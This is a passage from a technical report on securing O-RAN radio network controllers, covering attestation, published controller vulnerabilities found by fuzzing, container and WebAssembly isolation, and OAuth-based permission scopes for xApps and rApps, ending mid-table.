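The checks took little time. After a slower first round, each one took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte of program, or just under 6 milliseconds for the 8.5-megabyte xApp, which is about a thousandth of the five-second interval. The 2026 study by Alimohammadi and colleagues tried four hash functions on an xApp of about 10 megabytes, and each finished in under 40 milliseconds. The checks run outside the xApp's control loop, so they don't directly delay its commands. But neither study tested many xApps at once on a busy controller, where the checks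 could compete with other work for processor time.

In the 2026 study's tests, the attestation prototype detected changes to existing code and the addition of new executable code, but not changes elsewhere in memory. It does not check writable memory, because the contents change during normal operation and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

This kind of check leaves a significant gap for machine learning because it would normally miss changes to a model's learned parameters, which are data rather than executable code. An operator could hash a fixed model separately. But if the model keeps learning from live traffic, its parameters are supposed to change, and a hash can't distinguish useful learning from the effects of poisoned data.

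The method also relies on the xApp to compute its own hash, and on the controller being uncompromised. Special security hardware could provide stronger evidence, but Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that operators can't assume every server has it. They found no requirement for attestation of running xApps or rApps in WG11's 2026 specifications. A WG11 study lists hash checks during operation as a possible requirement but raises doubts about their feasibility. The two prototypes resolve some of those doubts for small xApps. Neither was tested with rApps, although their slower control loops should make the timing easier.

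### When the approved program is the problem

Suppose a malicious supplier hides code in the energy saver that will degrade service months later. The supplier signs the package with its own key, so the signature is valid. The bill of materials can be accurate, since it lists components and not what they do. The provenance is also correct, because the program came from the approved source code and build system. The hidden code stays inactive during the test, and the permissions are no broader than a legitimate energy saver would need.

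Attestation doesn't detect the attack either. The controller's trusted copy contains the same hidden code, so the hashes match before, during and after the attack. A match shows only that the operator is running the approved program. A program with no malicious code but a bad forecast will also pass attestation while it switches off the wrong cell.

Gajjar and colleagues cite a US government review that found dormant code and backdoors often escape detection at onboarding. They compare this to mobile app stores, where malicious apps still reach many users despite automated and manual vetting. The comparison is reasonable, though an operator choosing a few dozen applications could examine each far more closely than an app store can. It could ask for the source code or commission an independent review. This might find the hidden code, but it would cost more and wouldn't be guaranteed to work.

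Signing is still worth requiring even when the supplier itself might be malicious. A signature makes it hard for the supplier to deny having delivered the program, and the operator can use a hash of the bad version to find every controller that runs it. But the operator has to watch what the application does in order to notice that something is wrong.

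## Isolating applications from the controller and from each other

Some bad applications will get through onboarding, and some good ones will crash. Isolation should confine the damage to the application at fault, so the controller and the other applications keep working. Each xApp on the main open-source controllers already runs in its own container, but since 2023 researchers have found several ways for one xApp to disrupt others without leaving its container.

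### Missing checks in the message system

In 2023, researchers at the National Taiwan University of Science and Technology worked with the security company Trend Micro to examine the O-RAN Software Community's near-real-time controller, which is open source and used in most published research. Trend Micro's *Opening Critical Infrastructure* describes their findings. The researchers assumed that an attacker already had an xApp running on the controller, through either a compromised supplier or a hijacked onboarding process.

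Three of the four reported problems have CVE numbers, which come from a public database of known flaws. The O-RAN Software Community's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* describes these numbers as a standard way for organisations to refer to the same flaw. The table lists the missing check behind each problem and the most direct fix.

| Problem | Missing check | Effect | Direct fix |
|---|---|---|---|
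| CVE-2023-40998 | Whether a message's stated length is possible | The E2 terminator crashes | Reject impossible lengths |
| CVE-2023-40997 | Whether the controller can decode the message | The E2 terminator crashes | Reject messages it can't decode |
| CVE-2023-41627 | Who sent a routing update | The E2 terminator loses contact with other components | Accept updates only from the routing manager |
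| Overwritten subscription | Whether another xApp already has the same subscription | The first xApp stops receiving reports | Keep a separate route for each subscriber |

A subscription can be overwritten even without an attacker. If the energy saver and the handover application both ran as xApps and subscribed to the same reports, the first to subscribe could stop receiving them. Another developer had independently reported this problem.

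Trend Micro's own recommendations are broader and include stricter vetting and a system that inspects messages between components, so that the operator can block dangerous ones until the developers fix the flaw. Such a filter should work well against malformed messages, but it would be less useful against a correctly formed routing update from the wrong sender, unless it also had a list of which components may send such updates.

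The two crashes are serious because everything between the controller and its base stations passes through the E2 terminator. Base stations should in principle keep carrying calls without it, though less efficiently. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) adds that in a network with several vendors, some E2 connections might have weaker protection because operators want short delays. Gajjar and colleagues also cite an audit of the community's software that found credentials written into the code and unsafe default settings.

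### Searching for crashes automatically

Yang, Rashid and colleagues (2024) at Pennsylvania State University then automated the search in *ORANalyst* using fuzzing, which means sending a program many varied inputs and watching for failures.

Fuzzing a controller is difficult because it consists of many separate programs. A message from a base station may pass through several of them before it reaches an xApp, and any of them might reject it. If testers sent messages straight to the xApp, they would find many crashes that couldn't happen in practice, because an earlier program would have rejected the message.

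ORANalyst avoids these false alarms by sending every test message over E2, as a base station would. It records normal traffic to trace which components handle each type of message, and in what order. It analyses their code to find the conditions a message must meet to get through each one. The test messages meet those conditions but vary in other ways. Testing starts with the components closest to the base station and works inwards.

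Yang and colleagues tested four xApps and six platform components from two open-source controllers, the O-RAN Software Community's and the Open Networking Foundation's SD-RAN. They found 19 new flaws, of which 17 caused crashes and two blocked a communication channel. Correctly formed messages could trigger 12 of the 19, so a filter that rejected only malformed messages would have missed most of them.

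These tests assumed one misbehaving base station and no hostile xApps, so they show how far a failure can spread but not directly what a malicious application could do. Eleven of the flaws were in xApps, where containers help because one xApp can crash while the others continue. Seven were in platform components, including five in the two controllers' E2 terminators. If an E2 terminator crashes, the controller loses contact with all its base stations. Restarting and reconnecting could take several minutes, and an attacker could cause another crash immediately afterwards.

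The remaining flaw was in a development kit for SD-RAN xApps. After certain errors, an xApp would keep trying to read from a dead connection and process no further messages. Every xApp built with the kit had this flaw, so running them in separate containers gives little protection. The failure is hard to notice because the base station receives no error and keeps sending reports.

Most of the fixes are ordinary programming, such as checking the real length of a list before reading it, checking for errors before using a result, and opening a new connection when the old one fails. Yang and colleagues reported all 19 flaws, which share 15 CVE numbers. Developers had confirmed nine of the flaws by publication.

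Yang and colleagues report that both controllers have been used outside the laboratory, the O-RAN Software Community's by China Mobile in a private 5G product and SD-RAN's by Deutsche Telekom in a field trial in Berlin. But a commercial supplier might have replaced or repaired the affected code, so an operator needs to check its own version.

In 2025 the Penn State group presented a larger total, which also covered base station software, at the Black Hat security conference. The speakers' abstract, Black Hat's *Open RAN, Open Risk* (2025), reports 26 flaws and 20 new CVEs. Conference Intel's *Uncovering Threats and Exposing Vulnerabilities in Next-Gen Cellular RAN* (2025) reports 22 CVEs for the same 26 flaws, but it is a third-party summary, so 20 is the better figure.

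### Errors that don't cause a crash

Testing tools can easily detect a crash, but they have much more difficulty detecting that an xApp has done the wrong thing and kept running, because there is usually no specification of exactly what that xApp should do.

In 2026 members of the same group addressed this with a tool called InvaRAN, which Yang, Ranjbar and colleagues describe in *Invariant-Guided Logical Testing of Open RAN Controllers*. The tool records the values of a program's variables while the program handles normal traffic, then looks for invariants, which are patterns that hold every time. For example, each base station might report only on its own cells. InvaRAN then sends the program varied messages and flags any that break a pattern but are still accepted. A researcher has to check whether each flagged case is a real flaw.

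Many patterns occur only by chance in the test traffic, so the tool prioritizes patterns in values that the program either checks and then uses in later processing, or uses without checking. This reduced 632 patterns to 85 for SD-RAN's handover xApp.

InvaRAN found nine new flaws in the two controllers ORANalyst had tested: seven logical errors and two crashes. Both crashes were present in the versions ORANalyst had examined, so 24 hours of fuzzing in each test state had missed them.

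Two of the logical errors are failures of isolation. In both controllers, the component that handles subscriptions deleted them without checking who had created them. An xApp with access to that component could therefore delete another xApp's subscription, although on SD-RAN it also needed the subscription's identifier. The other xApp would then stop receiving measurements. The fix is to accept a deletion request only from the xApp that created the subscription. The researchers reported both flaws, but their paper doesn't list either as confirmed or patched.

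SD-RAN's handover xApp accepted measurements from a base station about cells that the base station didn't control. It could also get stuck ignoring a phone if its record of the phone's current cell was wrong. A malicious base station that knew the right identifiers could exploit these two flaws together to make the xApp stop managing a phone that was still connected.

Yang and colleagues recommend fixing both flaws by checking which base station controls each cell and by correcting records that don't match the network. The second fix is useful even without an attacker, since a lost acknowledgement could also leave a wrong record. Isolating xApps from each other would not help here, because the false report arrives by the normal route.

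### What causes the flaws

In *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026) combined specifications, research papers and CVE records in a database that links threats, software and known flaws. They then counted the types of weakness associated with the CVEs.

| Type of weakness | Entries |
|---|---|
| Memory safety, such as reading or writing past the end of a list | 11 |
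| Resource exhaustion, such as an endless loop | 5 |
| An internal check that stops the whole program when it fails | 3 |
| Missing authorisation | 1 |
| Poor checking of input values | 1 |

Memory safety accounts for just over half of the 21 entries, partly because of how researchers searched. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes, which memory errors often cause. Villa and colleagues attribute 18 of the CVEs to two fuzzing papers. They give two different totals for CVEs from research papers, 20 and 23, so fuzzing found either 90% or 78% of them. InvaRAN used a different method and found mostly logical errors, including two missing authorisation checks. Missing authorisation checks may well be more common than their single entry suggests.

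Villa and colleagues recommend writing new components in memory-safe languages such as Rust or Go. This is good advice, but it wouldn't prevent most outages of this kind. Of the 17 crashes that Yang and colleagues found with ORANalyst, nine were in Go code. When a Go program tries to read past the end of a list, it normally stops instead of corrupting memory. This makes the component much harder for an attacker to take over, but it still goes down.

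The database also supports Riggio's point that researchers have paid more attention to the near-real-time controller than to the non-real-time one. Villa and colleagues list 25 papers with experiments on the near-real-time controller and only one on the non-real-time controller, although WG11's threat model links a similar number of threats to each (77 and 75, respectively).

### What the containers still share

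The overwritten and deleted subscriptions show the limits of containers. In both cases, the xApp sends a request to a service that it has good reason to use, and the service mishandles the request. The xApp does not read another container's memory or files.

Besides the message router and the database, xApps share an orchestrator, the software that starts, stops and restarts containers. Both controllers the Penn State group tested use Kubernetes, an open-source orchestrator. A fault or careless setting in any of these shared services can affect every application that relies on it.

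Applications also share the base stations. In one experiment in *VOTA* (2025), an xApp on another open-source controller, FlexRIC, sent so many subscription requests that it disrupted a base station's service. The xApp needed only its normal ability to subscribe to measurements. The natural fix would be to limit how many requests each xApp may send.

rApps may have similar problems. Riggio cites a study in which a malicious rApp used the non-real-time controller's message broker, which distributes data to applications, to listen in on performance measurements without detection. Checking each rApp's right to receive each stream of data would address this.

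An xApp with permission to write to the shared database can enter false data without exploiting any flaw, and isolation can't prevent that.

Designers of software-defined networks faced a similar problem a decade earlier. In these networks, a central controller decides how switches forward traffic, and applications on the controller influence those decisions. Seungwon Shin and colleagues showed in 2014 that simple failures in an application could crash several well-known controllers, causing the operator to lose control of the network.

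A controller called Rosemary ran each application as a separate process, monitored its processor and memory use, and checked its permissions before giving it access to sensitive functions. Even with these protections, Rosemary performed competitively with other controllers of the time. Containers already run xApps as separate processes, but resource limits and permission checks depend much more on how the supplier builds the controller and how the operator configures it.

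### Adding layers around a container

An operator can reduce what a container exposes in several ways. Each layer limits something different, and some are off by default in Kubernetes.

**Namespaces** are the Linux feature that gives each container its own view of the server. The energy saver can see its own files, processes and network connections, but not those of the handover application. However, containers on the same server normally share one kernel, the core of the operating system, and a kernel flaw could let a program escape its container. Giving a container administrator rights over the server would undo most of the separation, so an xApp should not have them. Kubernetes also uses "namespace" to mean a group of containers, but putting two xApps in different groups doesn't by itself stop them from exchanging traffic.

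**System call filters** make it harder for an application to escape its container. A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file or send data. Linux has hundreds of these calls, and most applications use only a fraction of them. A filter blocks the rest, so an application can't use them to exploit flaws in the kernel code that handles them. Kubernetes can apply a standard filter, but the operator usually has to turn it on. A filter made for one xApp would be stricter, but it could break the xApp when an update uses a new call.

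**Default-deny traffic rules** block all traffic between containers except the connections that the operator allows because an application needs them. Without such rules, Kubernetes normally lets any container contact any other. The handover xApp needs the message router and the database, but it probably has no reason to contact the energy saver directly. Rodgers and Harvey found that many xApps bypass the normal message system, and those xApps would stop working until the operator approved their direct connections.

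These rules usually filter traffic by address and port, not by message content. They could block an xApp's false routing updates to the E2 terminator if genuine updates used a separate port. If routing updates and ordinary messages shared a port, the rules would have to let both through. The operator should also test the rules, because Kubernetes accepts them even when the cluster's networking software doesn't enforce them.

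**Separate orchestrator credentials** limit what an application can ask Kubernetes to do. By default, Kubernetes gives each container a credential for sending it requests. The credential's rights are normally very limited, but containers in the same group share one account unless the operator sets up separate ones. If one xApp needs extra rights and the operator adds them to the shared account, every xApp in the group gets them. It would also be harder to tell from the Kubernetes logs which xApp had sent a request. Most xApps don't need to manage containers, so the simplest solution is to remove their credentials.

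**Resource quotas** stop one application from using up the server's processor time and memory. An xApp that reaches its processor limit slows down, and one that exceeds its memory limit is usually shut down. Because suppliers can leave these limits out of the descriptor, the operator should set its own. Quotas probably wouldn't have prevented the disruption in *VOTA*, since sending subscription requests takes little processor time or memory. Preventing that disruption requires a limit on the requests.

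None of these layers would reliably have stopped one xApp from deleting another's subscription. An xApp needs to contact the subscription service to manage its own subscriptions, so the operator can't block that connection. Only the service can check whether a subscription belongs to the xApp sending the delete request.

There is also little direct evidence of how well these layers work in a radio network. Villa and colleagues found no experimental security studies of the O-RAN cloud platform, even though WG11's threat model links 72 threats to it. The case for using these layers comes mainly from experience with other cloud software. That experience is relevant because the containers and orchestrator are largely the same, but it doesn't show how a strict configuration would affect a busy controller.

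### WebAssembly sandboxes for dApps

Isolation is harder for dApps because they would run alongside the base station's software and have less than 10 milliseconds to act. Several existing designs run them directly on the server without a sandbox. A faulty dApp could then take processor time from other dApps or from the base station.

*Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (Esper, Freitas and colleagues, 2026) proposes using WebAssembly, a program format originally developed to run untrusted code in web browsers. The supplier compiles the dApp into a WebAssembly module. On the base station's server, a program called a runtime loads the module and gives it its own area of memory.

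The module can't make system calls. It can only call the host functions that the base station's supplier or operator chooses to provide. The prototype provided six, all for opening, using and closing network connections. None of them can read the server's files, so a dApp in this sandbox can't read those files even if it was written to do so.

The runtime also counts the instructions the dApp executes. In the prototype, each dApp received a fixed budget of instructions, known as gas, for each 10-millisecond period. A dApp that used up its budget had to wait for the next period.

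Esper and colleagues tested this with two artificial dApps, one meant to use about 60% of the available processing and the other 20%. Both ran as intended at first, but when the smaller one began trying to use all the processing it could get, neither met its target. After the researchers turned on metering, the larger dApp returned to roughly its intended rate. Both dApps were in WebAssembly sandboxes throughout, so separate memory alone had not protected the larger one.

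The team also measured the sandbox's overhead, using a dApp that detects other transmissions and reports to the base station which frequencies to avoid. They ran the dApp directly on the server, in a container and in WebAssembly.

| | Directly on the server | Container | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay of the control loop | 105.75 microseconds | 113.63 microseconds | 149.44 microseconds |
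| Increase in delay | – | 7.45% | 41.31% |
| Increase in processor use | – | 64.84% | 28.91% |
| Memory use | 9.70 MB | 2.93 times as much | 3.28 times as much |

WebAssembly added the most delay, but the total delay was only about 1.5% of the 10-millisecond limit. It used less processor time but slightly more memory than the container. Esper and colleagues attribute the extra delay mainly to metering, although they say identifying its sources will take more work.

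These results are promising, but the test conditions were easy. The test used a fast desktop processor and a radio signal looped straight back to the receiver, with a single dApp in the delay measurements. The figures are medians, but whether a control loop meets a strict deadline depends on its slowest runs. A small, busy server at a cell site might give quite different results.

The comparison with containers is also incomplete. Esper and colleagues argue that instruction budgets are more predictable than the way containers share processor time, but they didn't test the misbehaving dApp in a container. Linux can set a firm cap on a container's processor time, but by default it applies the cap over periods of 100 milliseconds, which is probably too coarse for a dApp that must act within 10 milliseconds. WebAssembly therefore plausibly has an advantage.

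The biggest limitation for machine learning might be WebAssembly's support for graphics processors and other accelerators, which is still at an early stage. Many models run much faster on this hardware. Existing dApps may also need rewriting. The one in the delay test was originally in Python, and the team rewrote it in C++ to avoid packaging the whole Python interpreter with it.

Esper and colleagues leave the security analysis for later. They haven't yet defined which attackers the sandbox should stop or compared its security with that of a container. Their misbehaving dApp used too much processing, but it wasn't written to escape the sandbox or misuse a host function.

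### What the specifications require and what suppliers decide

WG11's rules cover some of the weaknesses that these tests exposed. Yang and colleagues cite REQ-SEC-API-11, which requires O-RAN programming interfaces to deny clients access by default to anything they shouldn't use. Both subscription-deletion flaws broke this rule. Gajjar and colleagues cite separate requirements for both controllers on authenticating access to shared data.

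A WG11 study goes further and concludes that the near-real-time controller must not assume that data from base stations is valid, and that access control and isolation must be strong enough to stop a misbehaving xApp from compromising the others. The goal is right, but the study doesn't specify how a supplier should build a subscription service to meet it.

The specifications leave most of that design to suppliers, including the messages that components exchange inside the controller. SD-RAN, for example, combines E2 termination, E2 management and subscription management in one program, while the O-RAN Software Community uses separate programs. A crash in SD-RAN's combined program could therefore stop all three functions at once. Neither xApp suppliers nor operators can assume that two controllers will contain a failure in the same way.

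This freedom also makes it hard to find flaws by checking a product against the rules. Of the nine flaws that InvaRAN found, Yang and colleagues count only two that broke an explicit requirement, four that conflicted with more general expectations about how the system should work, and three that no rule covered. To find even the two clear violations, a reviewer would have had to examine the controller's internal interfaces one by one.

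An operator can get better evidence by asking the supplier to run a deliberately misbehaving xApp on a test controller. The xApp should try to delete another application's subscription, send a routing update and exceed its share of resources. The supplier should show that the controller blocks each attempt and that the other applications keep working. The operator should repeat the test after each controller update, because a new version could remove a check.

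## Limiting what each application may read and command

A container can stop the energy saver from accessing other programs' files, but the energy saver still has to get measurements from the controller and send it commands. The operator has to decide which measurements and commands to allow. An application's scope is the set of data it may read and commands it may send. A narrow scope limits the harm from a malicious supplier, an intruder or an honest mistake, so the operator doesn't need to know which of these it faces.

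### How a request gets approved

Suppose the energy saver is an rApp that requests last night's traffic figures for one district. It needs a unique identity, normally a certificate. When it connects to the platform, each side checks the other's certificate. This mutual authentication stops an impostor from posing as the energy saver and a fake platform from sending it false figures.

The rApp then asks an authorisation server for an access token, a short signed message stating what its holder may do, and attaches the token to its request. A policy enforcement point intercepts the request before it reaches the data. A policy decision point checks the request against the operator's rules, and the enforcement point then allows or blocks it. Katsis and colleagues take this division of work from zero-trust guidance by NIST, the US standards institute.

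Most systems issue tokens under a standard called OAuth 2.0. *Securing 5G OpenRAN with a Scalable Authorization Framework for xApps* (Atalay, Maitra and colleagues, 2022) uses a common token format that lists the issuer, subject, recipient, expiry time and a scope such as "read" or "write". The server signs the token, so the recipient can check that nobody has altered it.

A thief can use a stolen token until it expires, which is a good reason to keep token lifetimes short. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *69 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2023* includes a study of threats to the OAuth framework. In 2025 WG11 strengthened its requirements on preset expiry times and least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs.

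The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists OAuth as the authorisation method for the A1 and R1 interfaces, but lists none for E2. For authentication, A1 and R1 use mutual TLS, which encrypts a connection and checks certificates at both ends, and E2 uses IPsec, a similar protocol. But Riggio writes that the specifications only recommend mutual TLS on R1 and don't require it for every service. Both accounts could be right, because the O-RAN ALLIANCE requires suppliers to build support for mutual TLS into programming interfaces, which doesn't ensure that operators use it everywhere.

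A bigger gap is in the contents of a scope, which the specifications cover in much less detail than how to transmit it. Riggio describes authorisation scopes on R1 as incompletely standardised. Two platforms could both use OAuth correctly while one limits the energy saver to load figures for a single district and the other gives it access to everything.

Riggio estimates that checking a token also adds 2 to 10 milliseconds to each call, depending on whether the platform checks it locally or queries a remote server. That delay hardly matters to an rApp that acts every few minutes, but it could matter to an xApp. The control requests that Feraudo and colleagues timed took an average of 4.5 or 7 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond check on each one would more than double the time, although the total would still be far below one second. The operators' priorities published by Deutsche Telekom cover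 both transactional and time-critical interfaces on the near-real-time controller, so suppliers can't leave the time-critical ones unprotected.

Where access limits are enforced also matters. *OZTrust* (2023), a design published by Nokia, enforces them in the path of the network traffic by tagging and verifying every packet for each xApp. Unlike a check inside the controller's message system, this might catch the many xApps that bypass that system.

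### Roles and attributes

Operators mostly write the decision point's rules in one of two ways. In role-based access control, the operator defines roles, attaches permissions to each and assigns the roles to applications. In attribute-based access control, rules are based on properties of the application, the data or command, and the circumstances.

Roles are easier to set up and review than attribute-based rules. But if an operator buys energy savers from two companies for two districts and gives both the role "energy saver", each can switch off cells in the other's district. The operator could create a role for each district, then for each supplier and time of day, but would soon have more roles than applications. A single attribute-based rule could let an energy saver switch off a cell only if the cell is in its assigned district and the time is between midnight and 5 a.m. The rule depends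 on accurate attributes, so someone has to keep the list of districts correct.

The specifications tend to base access control on roles. Katsis and colleagues report that WG11 requires role-based control on O1 and on O2, the interface to the cloud platform. They also review a survey that describes WG11 as recommending roles for database queries. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 list, O1 uses NACM, a standard that sets rules for groups of users, much like roles, and O2 uses OAuth, which can carry a scope that the server derived from either roles or attributes. An operator can therefore probably add attribute-based rules, but the specifications don't supply them.

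ABElity, a research system that Katsis and colleagues review, encrypts policies and models so that an rApp can decrypt them only if its attributes match, for example on both purpose and region. An rApp without the right attributes cannot decrypt them even if it has a valid certificate and a suitable role. The encryption requires a lot of computation, and Katsis and colleagues point out that the design cannot immediately withdraw an attribute from an rApp that starts to misbehave.

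Under zero trust, which the O-RAN Alliance says WG11 adopted as an assumption in 2020, permissions should also change with circumstances. The decision point might block an application after it fails attestation or after researchers find a flaw in one of its libraries. Blocking an energy saver is sensible because the network can run without it for a day. Automatically blocking a handover xApp in the middle of the evening could cause more trouble than the flaw, so the operator should decide beforehand which applications it can do without.

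WG11 is still trying to reach "Initial", the second of four stages in a US government maturity model. The O-RAN ALLIANCE says the rules for dividing up and monitoring the network need more work.

### An authorisation framework for xApps

Atalay and colleagues built one of the first complete systems for granting permissions to xApps. They were concerned that a malicious xApp could read messages intended for other xApps or impersonate one to send commands. Their framework has a central server and a small client program that runs beside each xApp and handles its requests.

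Atalay and colleagues trust the base stations, the orchestrator and the operator's central management system, including the non-real-time controller. They don't trust xApp suppliers or the near-real-time controller. WG11 had suggested that the near-real-time controller should issue the tokens. Atalay and colleagues objected that this would put a critical security function next to general management software that an attacker might compromise, so they made the authorisation server separate.

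In Atalay and colleagues' framework, a compromised controller couldn't issue tokens, but it would still carry commands to the base stations, which don't check tokens. The framework also relies on containers to confine programs, so it offers no protection against a program that escapes from one.

Suppose the handover xApp wants traffic forecasts from another xApp. The process has six steps:

1. The handover xApp's client creates a profile with an identifier, a name, the services on offer, and the xApp's status, location and current load.
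2. The client and the server authenticate each other by exchanging cryptographic challenges.
3. The client registers, and the server stores the profile.
4. The client asks which xApps offer traffic forecasts. The server returns a list, and the client picks the least busy one.
5. The client requests a token for that xApp and states the access it wants. The server compares the request with a table of permissions and either signs a token or refuses.
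6. The client sends the token with its request for a forecast. The forecasting xApp's client checks the token before it releases any data.

For the last step, the forecasting xApp's client can either fetch the server's public key once and use the stored key to check later tokens itself, or send each token to the server for checking. In a test with 100 consecutive requests, the requester waited about twice as long when the client sent tokens to the server. Local checks therefore suit frequent requests, but a client that checks only the signature and expiry time will not know if the operator has withdrawn a permission since the server issued the token.

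The other tests measured how the server performed with many clients. More processing threads let it handle more clients per second, but the gain from 12 to 20 threads was small compared with the gain from 2 to 6, because the processors spent more time switching between tasks. With 50 clients at once, the initial authentication used the most processing, registration used very little, and discovery and token requests fell in between. The clients did little work.

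These results suggest that permissions add an acceptable delay, especially since an xApp authenticates when it starts and can reuse a token. But Atalay and colleagues timed the framework's own operations, not the control loop of an xApp steering a radio network, and they did not test whether the framework would stop the malicious xApp in their threat model. tolgaoa's GitHub repository, *xApp Repository Function (XRF) for OpenAuthorization 2.0 Enablement*, describes the code as the beginnings of a server that developers could later integrate into the open-source controller.

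Katsis and colleagues object that the framework comes with no explanation of how operators should define or enforce the security policies. This is slightly harsh, because the server has a permissions table and rejects, for example, a request to write to a read-only service. But the server fills in that table from what each provider offers. The table can show that forecasts are readable, but the framework's paper doesn't explain how an operator would decide that the handover xApp needs forecasts and the energy saver doesn't. Katsis and colleagues also note that using the framework between xApps and the controller would require changes to the controller and the standards. Until then, the framework mainly governs requests between xApps, while most of the serious harm would come from commands to base stations.

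### Hundreds of settings

Katsis and colleagues propose limiting applications at three levels. The operator should decide whether an application may run on a given controller, which base stations it may reach from there, and what it may read or change on each one. Installing an application on a controller shouldn't automatically grant it any of these permissions.

Of the three limits, restricting which base stations an xApp can reach probably gives the most protection for the effort. A controller might manage base stations across a whole city, but an xApp bought for one district has no reason to contact those outside it. The rule is short and easy to check, and it limits the damage from any fault in the xApp, including unforeseen ones. It also keeps two applications with similar jobs from accidentally commanding the same base station.

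Limits within a base station are much harder to set, because the O-RAN specifications define hundreds of parameters and procedures. They group these into service models, and one model, RAN Control, covers very different actions. An xApp can use it to hand a phone over to another cell, change how often a phone wakes up to listen for data, or change how much capacity a class of traffic receives. If the operator gave the handover xApp permission to use the whole model, the xApp could do all of these. Approving each parameter separately would mean getting a very long list right, and doing so again after the next update.

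Katsis and colleagues suggest using task scopes to avoid both problems. A task is a limited job together with the permissions needed to do it. The task "collect performance metrics for a cell" would let an application read signal quality, radio capacity usage and error rates, but not change anything. Another task would be setting the service quality of a phone's data connection, which alone involves 22 parameters. The operator would approve the task, and the controller would work out the parameters.

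Tasks can also form a tree. The task "Control phones' access to a cell" would contain the service-quality task and others, and the operator could grant the whole branch or a single part of it. Because the specifications and applications keep changing, Katsis and colleagues would like software to compare machine-readable specifications with a description of each application and identify permissions the application no longer needs.

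This is a good idea, but it is a research proposal with no results yet on how well it works. Someone would have to define the tasks, and defining them too broadly would bring back the original problem. The automatic version would also depend on an accurate description of the application. If the supplier writes that description, it has an incentive to request more access than the application needs, even if just to avoid asking again later.

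### What a wider scope exposes

Riggio tested how much the scope affects privacy. The experiment used the O-RAN Software Community's non-real-time controller on one server, with a traffic emulator in place of a radio network. The emulator drew on public measurements that people had collected while driving with 4G equipment. An rApp gathered data for 24 emulated hours under each of three scopes, and Riggio averaged the results over ten runs.

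| Scope | What the rApp could read | Exposure after 24 hours | Average time to rebuild a mobility profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Load on each cell | 0.31 | Not possible |
| Moderate | Load and handover records | 0.56 | 14.3 hours |
| Broad | All available management data, including aggregated user behaviour | 0.89 | 4.7 hours |

The 95% confidence intervals were 12.1 to 16.5 hours for the moderate scope and 3.9 to 5.5 hours for the broad one. Under the broad scope, exposure levelled off after about 20 hours.

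The exposure score is a normalised entropy, which measures how widely the readings are spread. Riggio divided the range of each measurement into 32 equal intervals, so every reading fell into one box in a grid. If *p* is the share of readings in a given box, the entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the boxes. The score is *H* divided by log₂ *K*, where *K* is the number of boxes that received any readings. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means the readings were spread evenly over those boxes.

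This is a rather indirect measure of exposure, because it ignores how sensitive the data are. It also tends to rise with the number of measurements. The minimal scope's two measurements give 1,024 possible boxes, while the broad scope's eight give about a trillion. Even a thousand cells reporting every minute would produce only 1.44 million readings a day, so under the broad scope most readings could easily land in boxes of their own and push the score towards 1. The increase from 0.31 to 0.89 therefore doesn't mean that the broad scope revealed nearly three times as much about subscribers.

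The mobility profile, the table of handover success rates by cell and hour, is easier to interpret. Riggio counted the profile as rebuilt when the reconstructed table's cosine similarity to the true table reached 0.85. Cosine similarity compares the patterns of two lists of numbers, and identical patterns score 1.

That threshold may be too easy to reach. If the true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a table with the same guess in every position would score about 0.87. The time of 4.7 hours also suggests this, because in that time an rApp could collect new records for at most six of the 24 hourly columns, and Riggio filled missing entries by interpolation. Comparing the rebuilt table with a simple guess would show how much the rApp had learned.

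The minimal scope excluded the handover success rate, so the rApp couldn't build a table of it, and the "not possible" result for that scope is true by definition. The experiment didn't test whether load figures alone could reveal where people go, though they would probably show a crowd moving from a stadium to a railway station.

Emulation adds further uncertainty. The confidence intervals cover variation between runs of the emulator, not differences between real networks, and measurements from test drives don't capture how a whole city's subscribers move, so an operator shouldn't rely on the exact times. The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that an application can't leak or misuse records it never receives, and that withholding one type of record can prevent a whole type of analysis.

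### A permitted command can still be harmful

A valid token shows that the energy saver is allowed to switch off a particular cell. The token does not include how many people are using the cell, and whether the energy saver should switch it off tonight depends on that number.

The platform checks policies before passing them on, but mainly for their format. According to Riggio, the policy service in the open-source non-real-time controller compares each policy with a schema to confirm that the required fields are present and that each value is within a declared range. It doesn't compare the policy with the application's earlier ones or with network conditions. A policy that cut a customer group's guaranteed download speed by a quarter would pass if the new speed was still within the range. The near-real-time controller and its xApps then carry out the policy without checking whether it makes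 sense.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists input validation as mandatory for programming interfaces. It is worth having because malformed messages caused some of the controller crashes that researchers have found. But a format check would accept the policy in Riggio's example at any hour because the policy is well formed, even though the same cut could be harmless at 3 a.m. and do real damage at noon.

The schema's ranges provide simple value limits, but they have to be wide because each range applies to every policy of that type, regardless of the application that sent it or the cell it affects. An operator could add tighter limits for each application, such as a maximum change per hour or a minimum number of cells that must stay on. Some limits could depend on network conditions, such as one that prevents an application from switching off a busy cell.

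The main advantage of value limits is that they work even if nobody notices an attack. Riggio makes a similar point about access controls, which restrict the settings a malicious rApp can affect before monitoring has detected anything. Value limits can't stop an application from giving slightly bad service within the permitted range for months. A limit on hourly changes could also block a sudden, large shift of traffic that might be the right response to a site failure. Riggio's experiments didn't test value limits, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

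### SDNShield as a precedent

In 2016, Xitao Wen and colleagues presented SDNShield, a permission system for applications that run on the central controllers of software-defined networks. The developer lists the permissions an application needs, such as reading the network's layout or adding forwarding rules. Filters can narrow each permission, for example by letting an application add rules only for certain traffic.

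The administrator writes a separate security policy that sets the boundaries, and SDNShield automatically reconciles the developer's list with it. The policy can also forbid combinations of permissions. An application might reasonably need either detailed network data or a connection to the outside world, but one with both could send the data to anyone. Such a rule is useful for rApps too, because checking each permission on its own would miss the risk.

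Wen and colleagues built a prototype, tested it against example attacks, and found that it added negligible delay. This is encouraging for O-RAN because it shows that a controller can enforce fine-grained permissions without much overhead. Radio networks are harder in one respect, because a command to switch off a cell looks the same whether the cell is empty or full, while a forwarding rule identifies the traffic it affects. The enforcement point would therefore also need current information from the network.

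### A minimal scope for the energy saver

A minimal scope for the energy-saving rApp in the running example might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part of the scope | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
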